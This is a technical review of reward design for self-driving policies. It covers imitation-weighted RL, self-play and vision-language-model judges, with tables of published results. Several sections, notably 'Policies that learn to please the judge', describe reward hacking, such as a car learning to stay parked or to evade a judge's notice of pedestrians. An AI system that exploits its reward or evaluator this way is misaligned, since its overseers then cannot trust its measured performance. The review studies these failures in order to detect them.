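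The tests were closed-loop only for the policy's car, so the surrounding traffic did not react to it. Ten seconds is also too short to show a car blocking a junction and provoking another driver into a risky overtake. The definition of failure leaves out harsh braking, tailgating and running a red light without hitting anything.

Lu and colleagues varied the reward on a tenth of the difficult data. The graded penalties above led to fewer failures than a plain −1 for each collision or departure from the road. This makes sense because a graded penalty is larger at 0.4 metres than at 0.8, even before the policy crashes. Small offsets helped, as did similar weights on the two parts. The failure rate was lowest at intermediate values of λ. A small reward for progress made the car drive considerably further without many more failures, but a large one made it less safe.

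### DriveDPO's ranking by similarity and safety

BC-SAC learns by driving in a simulator. *DriveDPO* trains on scores that a simulator has calculated for a fixed menu of 8,192 trajectories. Each trajectory *i* has a distance *dᵢ* from what the human did and a score *Sᵢ* from the rule-based NAVSIM benchmark. In the first stage, the policy learns to match these target probabilities:

$$p_i \;\propto\; S_i \; e^{-0.1\,d_i}$$

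A trajectory with a score of zero gets zero probability, however human it looks. Among the rest, doubling the score offsets about 6.9 units of extra distance (ln 2 divided by 0.1), where the distance combines the differences at every point of the trajectory. The 0.1 has the same role as λ, and the researchers set it by hand.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation on pairs of trajectories. The preferred trajectory has the highest target probability in a sample of 1,024. The rejected trajectory is the one closest to the human's among those that score below 0.3. The policy therefore learns to avoid trajectories that look like human driving but would end badly.

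| Training signal | Avoids at-fault collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to humans only | 97.6 | 92.9 | 77.5 | 82.5 |
| Rule-based score only | 95.3 | 88.7 | 85.9 | 87.2 |
| Both | 97.9 | 93.6 | 84.0 | 88.8 |
| Both, then preference pairs | 98.5 | 94.8 | 84.3 | 90.0 |

The policy trained only on the rules had more collisions than the one that only copied people, but its total score was higher because it made more progress and stayed on the road more often. So human examples helped even with a reward that multiplies everything by a collision score.

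NAVSIM scores a single four-second plan against traffic that doesn't react, so it isn't a closed-loop test. DriveDPO had also trained on that score. On Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test with 220 short simulated routes, DriveDPO completed 30.62% without a violation, about one route more than the best older method in the comparison, which completed 30.00%.

*Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a successor that labels individual trajectories as desirable or undesirable instead of pairing them. It labels only the quarter of candidates closest to the human driver's trajectory. If the human tailgated, a trajectory that keeps a longer following distance may fall outside that quarter and never count as desirable. Chen and colleagues tested the method only on NAVSIM.

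### Self-play with half an hour of human driving

Imitation can also play a much smaller part. In self-play, copies of one policy control all the cars in a simulator and learn by driving among each other. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave each copy 1 point for reaching its destination, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and nothing else. They first trained a small imitator on recordings of Waymo's expert drivers. During self-play, they penalised the policy for giving low probability to actions that were likely under the imitator.

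This is nearly the second term of BC-SAC's objective, with one useful change. The penalty applies in the states the policy reaches instead of those in the recordings, so imitation also influences the policy in unfamiliar situations, where the imitator's prediction of what a person would do is only a guess.

The researchers tested the policies on 10,000 nine-second scenes in which the other road users replayed their recorded movements.

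| Method | Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Reached the goal safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | none | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with imitator | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with imitator | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Best imitation model | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

Training with half an hour of human driving data cut at-fault collisions by two thirds but more than doubled departures from the road, so the share of successful drives hardly changed. The benefit is clearer in the severity of the crashes, as at-fault collisions with a change in speed above 15 mph fell from about 50 to about one. The imitator itself drove poorly, with a success rate of 37% after 30 minutes of data, so it seems to work as a gentle bias rather than a model to copy.

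The reward explains why self-play needed this bias. It contains no term for delay, but RL discounts later rewards, here by 1% per step of a tenth of a second. Self-play alone finished in 38 steps on average, and the version with the imitator took 64. Arriving 26 steps later multiplies the reward by 0.99²⁶, or 0.77. A policy that maximises discounted reward would therefore rush even if this added a crash risk *q*, as long as

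$$1 - 2q > 0.77$$

which allows a risk of up to about 11.5%. The designers never chose that exchange rate between time and crashes. The imitator mostly hid it by making the car drive at a human pace.

The form of the imitation term matters too. *SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) also tied self-play to a model of human driving. Penalising differences between the policy's action probabilities and the model's made the driving more realistic. Rewarding the policy for choosing actions to which the model assigned high probability did not make the driving more realistic, and it made the driving less varied, since a policy can earn that reward by always choosing the most common action.

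In the 200 hardest scenes that Cornelisse and colleagues selected, at-fault collisions rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%. Some were unavoidable, because replayed cars cut in abruptly. The tests also gave the policy the exact position of everything around it, whereas a real car has to estimate positions from its sensors.

### Closed-loop and road tests in 2026

AlpaSim, a simulator from NVIDIA, tests more of the system. It builds scenes from real recordings and renders new camera images as the car moves, so a policy has to handle the views that result from its own mistakes. Other traffic still follows the recording. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), who came third in NVIDIA's 2026 challenge, ran several published policies on 433 AlpaSim scenes. A scene scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least 4 metres from its route.

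| Policy | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim score | Scenes with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, RL on trajectory scores | 89.5 | 0.185 | 299 |
| DrivoR, trained to predict rule-based scores | 93.7 | 0.349 | 217 |
| openpilot, as shipped | 82.0 | 0.377 | 247 |
| The organisers' model, further trained in AlpaSim | 88.6 | 0.774 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 | 35 |

The best policy on NAVSIM failed in half of the AlpaSim scenes. The comparison disadvantages the first three, which weren't trained in this simulator, whereas Gao and colleagues developed their method on these 433 scenes. Even so, a reward calculated on recorded scenes doesn't guarantee good driving once the car's own errors affect its sensor input.

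Lao Siji starts from openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and adds a penalty much like Waymo's for coming within 0.3 metres of the road edge or another road user. It trains the policy without RL, using a program with access to the map to generate examples of how to return to the path from positions the policy itself has reached. Most of the gain over plain imitation came from these recovery examples, and adding the clearance penalty to them made no measurable difference. The penalty can push a planned path sideways but can't make the car brake, so a rule-based limit keeps the car from hitting the vehicle ahead. Without that limit, the number of scenes that scored zero rose from 35 to 103.

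*Improving While Deployed* (2026) also found limits to fixed objectives. Its base policy succeeded in 70.87% of difficult closed-loop scenes. Directly imitating human takeovers raised this to 75.30%, and the paper's own method of learning from takeovers raised it to 81.60%. Optimising for predefined goals such as avoiding collisions did slightly better than the paper's method in encounters with oncoming traffic, which moves fairly predictably, but gained little elsewhere.

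*Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) tested an imitation policy on a real vehicle before and after RL to optimise the NAVSIM score. RL had raised the score from 0.861 to 0.904 in simulation. On the road, the RL version got further in all six pairs of drives, averaging 51.6 metres of the 144-metre route compared with 41.2 for the imitation policy, so the direction of the improvement carried over. However, neither version had been trained on data from the test vehicle, and the safety driver had to stop every drive in the first half of a curve.

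Longer road tests provide less evidence about the penalty. *EponaX* (2026) reports 64 interventions over about 240 km in Shanghai, 12 of them related to safety, but these totals reflect a complete system, not the penalty alone. *DriveZero* (2026) deployed a policy trained by RL without human demonstrations on a small fleet and showed it driving on a crowded urban road. This suggests that imitation may not be necessary, but a road demonstration can't establish how often such a policy fails.

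### Does imitation spare the designer a full reward?

Lu and colleagues call reward design an open problem and say that imitation lets them avoid it, because the reward then only has to cover safety. This claim has some merit. Their reward has two terms, compared with the 12 features in Rosbach and colleagues' reward, and BC-SAC drove more naturally than RL alone, which swerved and accelerated abruptly.

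But the designer still has to choose two offsets, two weights, a discount rate and λ for BC-SAC. Training alternates eight RL updates with one imitation update, at different learning rates, and those numbers also affect the balance between the two. Lu and colleagues found their settings by trying combinations, and they acknowledge that the trade-off is heuristic. Knox and colleagues found the same trial and error in hand-written rewards, though BC-SAC's reward has fewer terms.

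Collision penalties in this literature also vary widely. Chang and colleagues used 0.75. *DeFIX* (Dagdanov, Eksen and colleagues, 2022), which used RL to handle scenes where an imitation policy had failed, used a hand-picked penalty of 1,500. The two penalties are on different reward scales. In *DeFIX*, a car driving at 10 m/s on a clear road earns at least 10 points per step, so a crash cancels the reward from at most 150 such steps.

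If the only reward is a collision penalty, just the ratio between the penalty and λ matters, because doubling both leaves the best policy unchanged. To see what the ratio does, return to the parked lorry. Suppose 80% of the recorded drivers pass it at 0.4 metres and 20% leave a full metre, and that passing takes one time step. If *x* is the probability that the policy passes close, the combined objective is

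$$-0.6\,x + \lambda\,\big[0.8 \ln x + 0.2 \ln(1 - x)\big]$$

The best *x* depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Probability of passing at 0.4 m |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.13 |

At λ = 1, the policy still usually follows the bad habit despite the penalty. If the pass takes ten steps, the penalty is 6 instead of 0.6 (ignoring the discount), and the policy follows the habit half the time at λ = 5. So a λ that is right for a brief close pass may be wrong for a long stretch of tailgating.

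When two actions earn the same reward, the best *x* equals the human share for any λ above zero. A small λ could therefore preserve harmless conventions while the penalty overrides dangerous ones. But two actions rarely earn the same reward, since even the discount favours the faster one.

### Keeping a fine-tuned policy close to its starting point

Many recent systems finish imitation before fine-tuning the policy with RL, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original policy. *AXE* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), another AlpaSim entry, gives this penalty a weight of 0.02 and ends a simulated drive at any collision or departure from the road. *Apollo World* (2026) uses a weight of 0.3 and keeps two imitation terms with weights of 0.5 and 0.1. These weights can't be compared directly because the rewards have different scales.

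*RoG-DAgger* (2026), which trains on corrections to the policy's own driving, limits forgetting by mixing seven parts of new data with three parts of old. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, argue that fine-tuning in sequence can make a policy drift and ties its performance to the imitator it started from, so they train the policy and the imitator side by side. Another obstacle, according to *OPTED* (2026), is that RL needs a great many exploratory steps, and a policy that drives from camera images needs newly rendered images at each one. *OPTED* therefore trains a teacher by RL without images and has it label the situations that the camera policy reaches.

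### Signs that the balance is wrong

If imitation is weighted too heavily, the policy matches held-out human drives closely but fails in hard scenes about as often as a policy trained only by imitation. Its collisions tend to look like MGAIL's, with the car clipping something during otherwise normal driving. Engineers can also check scenes where the recorded driver came too close to something. If the policy leaves the same small gap even though a larger one would not have delayed the car, it has copied the habit despite the penalty.

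If imitation counts for too little, the car may swerve, steer and brake as hard as it can, or arrive much sooner than a person would. It may also break rules that the reward leaves out. Lim and colleagues warn that their planner can drive through a red light, because the scores it learned from don't include traffic lights. Raising λ may hide such a gap, but adding the missing rule to the reward is more reliable.

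If the collision penalty is too large, the car drives too cautiously. It has fewer failures per scene but makes less progress, so engineers should also report failures per mile. An offset that is too large has a similar effect. With Waymo's 1-metre offset, a car loses reward in any gap less than 2 metres wider than itself, including on many streets with parked cars on both sides. If the penalty is too small, the car makes good progress but occasionally crashes at high speed, which an average collision rate can fail to reveal.

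Training builds these choices into the network. If a regulator later requires more room for cyclists, engineers would normally have to retrain the policy, whereas they could change a safety filter's threshold in minutes. The software by Cornelisse and colleagues might avoid retraining, because the policy can take λ and the penalties as inputs and could learn to drive under many settings. They kept those inputs fixed in their experiments, so it is not yet clear how well a car would respond to changes in them.

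## Using vision-language models as judges of driving

A hand-written collision penalty covers only the dangers its designer thought of, and people can't rate the millions of situations a policy encounters in training. A vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text, might rate some of them instead. Researchers have used VLMs and related models as judges in four ways.

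| Use | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring frames during RL | An image and one or two sentences about good or bad driving | A number for each frame | Small per frame, but training can need millions of frames |
| Choosing between two trajectories | Camera images, a top-down map of each trajectory, the car's speed | A or B, usually with reasons | One run of a large model per pair |
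| Labelling pairs for later training | Several seconds of camera images and a set of candidates | The best candidate, which makes a pair with each of the others | One run per scene |
| Grading stated reasons | A driving model's written reasons and its trajectory | An extra term in the reward | One check per answer sampled in training |

Engineers can do all of this before the car goes on the road. That matters because a large VLM takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to answer (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026, *DriveVLM-RL*), while a car needs a new command every 20 to 100 milliseconds.

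### Scoring an image against a sentence

The cheapest judge doesn't write anything. CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, turns an image into one list of numbers and a sentence into another. Training makes the two lists similar when the sentence describes the image. The usual measure of similarity between lists *u* and *v* is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\text{sim}(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

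Ye, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *LORD*, turned this into a driving reward. They argue that a collision has a recognizable appearance and "drive safely" does not, so their reward is 1 minus the similarity between the current scene and a sentence such as "a collision is happening".

Ye and colleagues tried it with images, video and text. In the text version, a program calculates the time to collision with each nearby vehicle and writes a warning if that time is short. A language model then compares the warning with the sentence about a collision, so a hand-written rule still measures the danger. The image and video versions also needed changes. The highway simulator draws cars as coloured rectangles, which would rarely have appeared in CLIP's training data, so they replaced the rectangles with realistic cars and rewrote the sentence to mention a white car hitting a blue one.

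LORD did better than the methods it was compared with in that simulator, where the car chooses from a few lane and speed changes. *VLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) retested it in CARLA, where the car has to steer and accelerate continuously, and the car learned to stay almost still. A parked car looks nothing like a collision, so it collects nearly the full reward at every step. This reward would pass the test in which Knox and colleagues compare a crash with a parked car, even though the car trained on it in CARLA didn't learn to drive.

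VLM-RL uses two sentences, one about a clear road without accidents and one about two cars that have collided:

$$r = 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{good}) - 0.5\,\text{sim}(\text{image}, \text{bad})$$

The program then converts *r* into a target speed. The target is zero when *r* is −0.03 or below and the top speed when *r* is 0 or above. It rises linearly in between, so an *r* of −0.01 gives two thirds of the top speed. The reward is a measure of how close the car's speed is to the target, multiplied by hand-written terms for lane position, heading and steadiness.

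| Reward | Average speed in training | Training episodes with a collision | Test routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | 0.08 km/h | 9.5% | 0% |
| LORD with a reward for speed | 18.1 km/h | 92% | 67% |
| Revolve, reward code written by a language model | 17.6 km/h | 76% | 83% |
| VLM-RL | 17.4 km/h | 68% | 93% |

These are averages over three training runs. Revolve's completion rate had a standard deviation of 24 points, so the gap between it and VLM-RL could be due to chance. The comparison with LORD is clearer, but much of the difference probably comes from the hand-written terms. None of the four methods that relied on image-text similarity alone completed a test route. With the hand-written terms and only one of the two sentences, VLM-RL completed 75% or 77% of the routes, depending on which sentence it used.

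The score also misses anything the sentences leave out. When Huang and colleagues plotted it for a car leaving the road, it hardly changed, because neither sentence mentions the edge of the road. They could add a sentence about the edge, but then they would be listing dangers by hand again.

The choice of CLIP model matters as much as the wording. During a side collision, the score from the largest of four versions fell to −0.14, while the smallest version's score stayed near −0.02. With the cut-offs above, a steady −0.02 sets the target speed at a third of the maximum before, during and after the crash. The policies also differed in ways nobody had asked for. The second-largest version produced the car with the fewest collisions, but it averaged only about 2 km/h. The second-smallest produced the fastest car, which also had the most collisions.

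### Missed motion

A single image can't show whether a pedestrian at the kerb is waiting or about to step out. DriveVLM-RL, a successor to VLM-RL, adds a larger VLM that receives several recent camera frames and describes the risk. CLIP then compares the current image with that description, and a close match lowers the reward.

The larger model can label only about one frame per second, so labelling every frame of a million-step training run would take 11.6 days. A small object detector therefore runs first and calls the VLM only if it finds a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or one of eight kinds of animal. It found at least one of these in about 11% of frames in sparse scenes and 66% in dense ones, which would cut the labelling time to between 1.3 and 7.6 days.

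In CARLA, this reduced the average collision speed from 10.09 km/h with the strongest earlier VLM reward to 1.75 km/h. Collisions stayed rare even when Huang and colleagues removed the explicit collision penalty, so the judge's score carries some information about danger.

But cars don't trigger the larger model, so if one cuts in when nobody is on foot or on two wheels nearby, the reward again depends on a still image. The formula also measures how well the description fits the image, not how dangerous the described situation is. "A pedestrian is waiting on the pavement" could fit one image as well as "a pedestrian is stepping into the road" fits another, and the reward would fall by about the same amount in both cases.

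### DriveCritic's choice between two trajectories

Comparing whole trajectories avoids having to score every frame. In *DriveCritic*, Song, Li and colleagues (2025) wanted a judge for cases that fixed rules get wrong. They started from EPDMS, the rule-based score used in the newer version of the NAVSIM benchmark. EPDMS multiplies safety checks by a weighted average of time to collision, progress, lane keeping and comfort.

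Trained human drivers get nearly full marks on the safety checks, but average only 0.87 for both progress and lane keeping on the test data. The lane check gives zero to a car that is more than half a metre from the lane centre for over two seconds, even if it is passing a stopped van. The progress check compares the car with the rule-based planner PDM-Closed, so a driver who slows down out of courtesy loses marks.

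Song and colleagues collected 5,730 pairs from such scenes. Each consists of the human driver's path and an alternative from a fixed set. In 3,289 pairs, one path keeps to its lane and the other makes more progress. In the other 2,441, the paths differ only in progress, and the human driver's path always makes less.

The judge is a VLM with 7 billion parameters. It receives a view from three front cameras, a top-down map of each path, the car's speed and acceleration, and the EPDMS scores for progress and lane keeping. It writes its reasoning and then picks A or B. In training, it first imitated 1,100 explanations written by GPT-5, then went through reinforcement learning that rewarded correct choices in the required format.

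| Judge | Accuracy on 1,166 test pairs |
|---|---|
| EPDMS | 41.4% |
| The same 7-billion-parameter model before training | 48.0% |
| GPT-5 without fine-tuning | 55.2% |
| Image classifier trained on the same pairs | 64.8% |
| DriveCritic after the first stage | 64.5% |
| DriveCritic after both stages | 76.0% |

EPDMS does worse than chance because of how Song and colleagues chose the pairs. When the two paths differ only in progress, the alternative always makes more progress, so EPDMS always ranks it higher. The labeller preferred the alternative in only 199 of the 503 test pairs of this kind, so EPDMS can agree with the labeller on only 39.6% of them. The pairs can test whether a judge handles exceptions to the rules, but they don't show how often EPDMS is wrong in ordinary driving, where a bad trajectory may simply hit something.

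Always choosing the human driver's path is also a better baseline than EPDMS for judging DriveCritic's 76.0%. The labeller preferred that path in 912 of the 1,166 test pairs, so this rule would score 78.2%. DriveCritic isn't told which path is the human's, so it can't apply the rule directly. But it could still score well by recognising what human driving looks like, without weighing progress against courtesy.

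One of the researchers labelled the whole test set and dropped the pairs that were too ambiguous to judge. Song and colleagues didn't measure how often other people agreed with these labels, so we can't tell how much of the remaining 24% is error and how much is reasonable disagreement with one person's judgment.

The training labels were automatic. In the lane-keeping pairs, the human's path counted as better by default, and GPT-5 labelled the rest using instructions drawn from the labeller's guideline. On the test set, the default was right in 91.7% of cases and GPT-5 in 82%. If the training pairs are similar, about one label in eight is wrong. GPT-5 scored lower in the table, at 55.2%. That figure comes from a different set of pairs, but much of the gap may be due to the instructions, which described what this labeller was looking for.

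### Order effects

When Song and colleagues swapped the order of the two trajectories, DriveCritic made the same choice in 81.8% of pairs. In the other 18.2%, it changed its choice, so exactly one of its two answers was right. Its accuracy barely changed, from 76.0% to 76.5%, so accuracy alone doesn't reveal this inconsistency. DriveCritic was therefore right in both orders on only 67% of pairs.

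Engineers could improve accuracy by asking DriveCritic about each pair in both orders and discarding the pair if the answers differ. By the same arithmetic, it would be right on 82% of the remaining pairs, though this takes twice the computation.

### DriveJudge and the choice of rules

VLMs are also poor at measuring distances. *DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows a case in which DriveCritic wrote that no vehicle was blocking the way, although one was, and chose the wrong path as a result. DriveJudge measures with rules instead. A VLM receives four frames and marks each of seven EPDMS checks as useful or questionable in the scene. The program then calculates the score from the useful checks.

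Suppose a car leaves its lane to pass roadworks and scores 1 for time to collision, progress and comfort but 0 for lane keeping. With equal weights, its average is 0.75. If the VLM marks lane keeping as questionable, the average leaves it out and rises to 1. An engineer can see which check the VLM switched off and can verify that choice more easily than a paragraph of reasoning.

Sun and colleagues trained the VLM on human driving that had scored badly on some rule. Annotators judged whether the driving was reasonable in each of 10,732 segments, which yielded 33,577 two-second clips. If a clip was reasonable but failed a check, the training label for that check was "questionable".

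They then tested DriveJudge and two newer general-purpose VLMs on 1,083 clips, of which 23.3% showed unreasonable driving. AUC in the table is the chance that a reasonable clip gets a higher score than an unreasonable one, so random guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | AUC | Accuracy with a pass mark of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Calling every clip reasonable | 50% | 76.7% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% | 54.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 56.6% | 65.7% |
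| GPT-5.4 | 48.6% | 76.6% |
| DriveJudge, 8 billion parameters | 78.9% | 83.5% |

GPT-5.4's scores were no better than chance at separating good driving from bad, and its accuracy is unimpressive next to the first row. Both general-purpose models scored clips directly, without the rules or any training on the task, and newer versions have since replaced them. A smaller model's AUC depended heavily on the setup. It was 50% when the model scored clips directly, 56% when it chose among rules, 69% when it scored directly after training, and 78% with both the rules and training.

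The result on DriveCritic's pairs is harder to interpret. DriveJudge reached 82.8% and DriveCritic 76.3% after Sun and colleagues removed 304 of the 1,166 test pairs as ambiguous. A measure based on distance from the human's path, which always favours that path, was right on 608 (70.53%) of the remaining 862 pairs. On the original 1,166 pairs it would have been right on 912, which is 304 more. So if the labels are unchanged, the labeller preferred the human's path in all 304 removed pairs.

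That is also the number of progress-only pairs in which the labeller preferred the human's slower path. If those are the pairs that were dropped, the test has no progress-only pairs left in which the slower path was preferred. This would favour DriveJudge, which scores the faster path higher whenever its progress check is on for both paths. The figures for GPT-5 and the image classifier are identical to those on the full set, so they may come from different pairs than DriveJudge's.

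The design has two other gaps. The seven checks don't include traffic lights, so a car that runs a red light without failing another check can get full marks. The formula also lets the VLM switch off the collision check. The prompt says this check should always count when other road users are visible, but making it compulsory in the program would be safer.

### Training on pairs that a VLM has labelled

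*VL-DPO* uses a judge's choices to train a planner directly. For each scene, a prediction model generates 12 trajectories. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, receives camera images from the last few seconds, a top-down picture of each trajectory, and the car's speed and route. It describes the scene, the important objects and the risks, then picks one trajectory. Pairing that trajectory with each of the others gives 11 pairs for direct preference optimisation.

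The picks were only slightly better than the prediction model's own favourites. Their average on Waymo's rater feedback score was 7.30, compared with 7.23. Training on them had a larger effect:

| Training | Rater feedback score | Average distance from the best-rated path |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.29 | 3.11 m |
| VLM pairs only | 7.44 | 3.79 m |
| Imitating the trajectory people rated highest | 7.84 | 3.08 m |
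| The same imitation, then human pairs | 8.01 | 2.67 m |
| The same imitation, then VLM pairs | 8.16 | 2.88 m |

Nearly two thirds of the headline 11.9% improvement comes from imitating trajectories that people had rated. Preference pairs from the VLM then added 0.32 points, and human pairs added 0.17. The VLM supplied 11 pairs per scene and the human ratings only three, so its larger gain doesn't show that the VLM is a better judge than people. The human pairs also brought the planner closer to the path that people liked best.

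The 11 pairs aren't independent either. If the VLM picks the second-best trajectory, one pair is wrong, but if it picks the worst, all 11 are. The errors of a judge that is usually right but occasionally misses a cyclist would therefore be concentrated in the scenes where it misses one.

### Rewards for stated reasons

Some driving models generate written reasoning before they produce a trajectory, and a reward can assess that reasoning too. Alpamayo-R1's reward penalises explanations that don't match what the car does. Yang and colleagues explain that a correct action with inconsistent reasoning may be right only by accident. Drive-R1 rewards an accurate trajectory, a correct high-level action and the required format, and penalises repetition. OmniDrive-R1 uses CLIP to test whether the reasoning refers to the right part of the image.

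Consistency between a model's explanation and its action is a weak test by itself. Suppose the car comes up behind a slower one, and the model writes that the car ahead is pulling away, so it can keep its speed. It does so and has to brake late. The explanation matches the action, but it is false. A reward for explanations has to depend on whether they are true of the scene as well as whether the action follows from them, and the trajectory still has to be tested separately.

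Training can teach a model to defend wrong choices. To produce training explanations for DriveCritic, Song and colleagues gave GPT-5 the preferred answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Where that answer was wrong, DriveCritic learned from a fluent argument for the worse trajectory. An engineer may later trust a choice more when it comes with such an argument than when the model answers only "B", without having any better reason to.

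It is also unclear how much written reasoning improves driving. Yang and colleagues list results for two planners built on the same VLM. NoRD doesn't reason in writing, while AutoVLA learns when to do so. NoRD has a higher rater feedback score (7.71 compared with 7.56) but a lower NAVSIM score (85.6 compared with 89.1). The planners also differ in other ways.

### Policies that learn to please the judge

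A judge can be accurate on a fixed set of trajectories and still be a bad reward, as was true of the rewards that Tien and colleagues learned from comparisons. Suppose 10% of a policy's trajectories are dangerous, and the judge passes all the safe ones and 2% of the dangerous ones. It is right 99.8% of the time, and only about one in 450 of the trajectories it passes is dangerous. But if the misjudged trajectories also save time, and the reward includes progress, reinforcement learning will make them more common, and they could become most of what the policy does.

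LORD's parked car is a harmless example of this. A car that stays just outside the camera angle or distance at which the judge notices a pedestrian would be more worrying. Yang and colleagues warn that a reward with several parts can rise because the policy exploits an easy part, so engineers should check each part separately. The published tests of DriveCritic and DriveJudge have not yet included training a planner, so their accuracy figures don't show how accurate they would be if a planner were trained to maximize their scores.

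### Checks before a judge becomes a reward

Several people should independently label both randomly drawn scenes and scenes where the rules fail. Engineers should keep the pairs people disagree on and report them separately, because dropping them can change which kind of driving ranks higher. They should also compare the judge with trivial baselines, such as always choosing the human's path or calling everything reasonable. Two of the results above look much less impressive next to those baselines.

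We can test whether the judge uses the right evidence by changing the input and checking that the verdict responds as it should. Swapping trajectories A and B should not change which one the judge chooses. Removing a pedestrian from the images should change the verdict if the judge gave the pedestrian as its reason. Reversing the order of the frames should affect the verdict when the danger depends on movement. If it doesn't, the judge is probably treating the clip as a set of still pictures.

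People miss hazards too, so a judge that agrees with them may still miss collisions. To check for this, engineers should run the judged trajectories in a simulator where traffic reacts to the car, record collisions, impact speeds and near misses, and count how many of the bad outcomes the judge rated acceptable. To be 95% confident that it accepts fewer than 1% of collisions, they need about 300 varied collision cases with no misses, however high its average accuracy over thousands of ordinary clips.

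The last check is a short trial of training against the judge. At regular intervals, engineers should give the highest-scoring trajectories to human raters, the simulator and a second judge that is not used in training. If the first judge's scores keep rising while the other measures stop improving, the policy has started to exploit the judge's mistakes and training should stop.

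## Testing a learned reward before and after conditions change

A learned reward may come from recordings, raters or a vision-language model, but engineers can test it in the same way. The cheapest tests come first:

1. Check how the reward ranks pairs of drives where the answer is obvious.
2. Calculate the crash rate at which it makes driving and staying parked equally good.
3. Optimise a planner against it and inspect the trajectories that score best.
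4. Repeat these tests in places, weather and traffic that the training data left out.
5. Let the planner drive in closed loop.
6. Monitor the cars in use, and start again from the top after every refit.

The first two steps need only a few invented drives and some arithmetic, so there is little excuse for skipping them.

### Pairs with an obvious answer

The crash and the parked car, which seven of nine published rewards ranked in the wrong order, make a good first pair. Knox and colleagues suggest applying such checks to learned rewards too. Where possible, the other pairs should differ in only one respect, so that the cause of a wrong ranking is easier to identify.

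| Better drive | Worse drive | What a wrong ranking suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stays parked | Crashes halfway | The crash penalty is too small |
| Hits a barrier at 20 km/h | Hits it at 60 km/h | The reward ignores severity |
| Passes a cyclist at 1.5 metres | Passes at 0.3 metres | Clearance is missing or counts too little |
| Waits at a red light | Runs it without hitting anything | The reward ignores traffic lights |
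| Takes the exit on its route | Drives safely past the exit | The reward ignores the route |

*DriveReward* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness of existing scores. A car that ignores its route, for example by missing its exit, can still score highly if it drives safely and legally.

Knox and colleagues describe a subtler case. If the reward is based on the share of the route covered, a taxi service that always drops passengers off halfway gets as much reward as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues would much rather use the service that cancels.

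A planner's reward usually covers a few seconds, so to score a whole drive, engineers must add up the rewards for the stretches the car actually drove. Ranking a pair of drives wrongly proves that the reward has a flaw, but a reward can rank every pair correctly and still have the wrong balance. For example, a crash penalty of 6 and one of 6 million may produce the same rankings.

### The crash rate the reward accepts

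Suppose a 10 km trip earns 10 points, staying parked earns 0, and a crash halfway earns 5 for the distance minus 1,000 for the crash. If the trip succeeds with probability *p*, setting out is exactly as good as staying parked when

$$10\,p - 995\,(1 - p) = 0$$

which gives *p* = 995/1,005, or about 0.990. There are then 99.5 successful trips for every crash. They cover 995 km, and the trip that ends in the crash adds another 5. So the reward is indifferent at one crash per 1,000 km, and any car that crashes less often than that should drive.

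In this example, the distance in kilometres equals the crash penalty. This holds for any trip length as long as the reward gives one point per kilometre and nothing for staying parked. A standard of one crash per million kilometres therefore requires a penalty of a million points.

The indifference point also depends on the value of staying parked. If leaving the passenger stranded carries a 5-point penalty, the indifference point falls to one crash per 665 km.

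A reward fitted to crash-free driving may fail this test because its training data doesn't show how large the penalty for a crash should be. A drive that ends in a crash halfway still contains 5 km of ordinary driving, which earns about 5 points. A neural network has to extrapolate the crash penalty from the smallest gaps in its training data. If it penalizes a crash by 3 points, the same as those gaps, about 3 km of ordinary driving is enough to offset a crash.

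Chen and colleagues argue that datasets of mostly safe driving are good enough for training planners but poor for training reward models, so they added trajectories with collisions and other errors. Their model then judged collisions correctly in 80.6% of cases, compared with 30% to 64% for general-purpose models that hadn't trained on the task. Training on such errors helps a reward model recognise a crash, but engineers still have to set the size of the penalty and then repeat the calculation with the complete reward.

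Tests should also check how much crash risk the reward accepts in everyday choices, since a planner rarely decides between a whole trip and staying parked. If the reward gives 0.1 points for arriving a second earlier and subtracts 1,000 for a crash, the planner will accept up to a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash to save one second.

### Optimising a planner against the reward

A reward can be accurate on human-like trajectories and still fail once a planner searches for the highest score. One reason is that a larger search gives random errors more chances to matter. *Evaluation Is All You Need for Multi-Modal Autonomous Driving* (2026) considers one best trajectory and *K* − 1 others that are each worse by γ. The scorer adds a random error ε to every true score. If *F* is the cumulative distribution of the errors and ε\* is the error on the best trajectory, the scorer picks the best one with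 probability

$$\mathbb{E}_{\epsilon^*}\big[F(\gamma + \epsilon^*)^{K-1}\big]$$

If γ is 3 and the errors have the distribution that gives the Bradley-Terry model, the scorer picks the better of two trajectories 95% of the time, but the best of 10 only 69% of the time and the best of 100 only 17%. In this model, a wrong choice is never more than γ worse than the best one, however many candidates there are.

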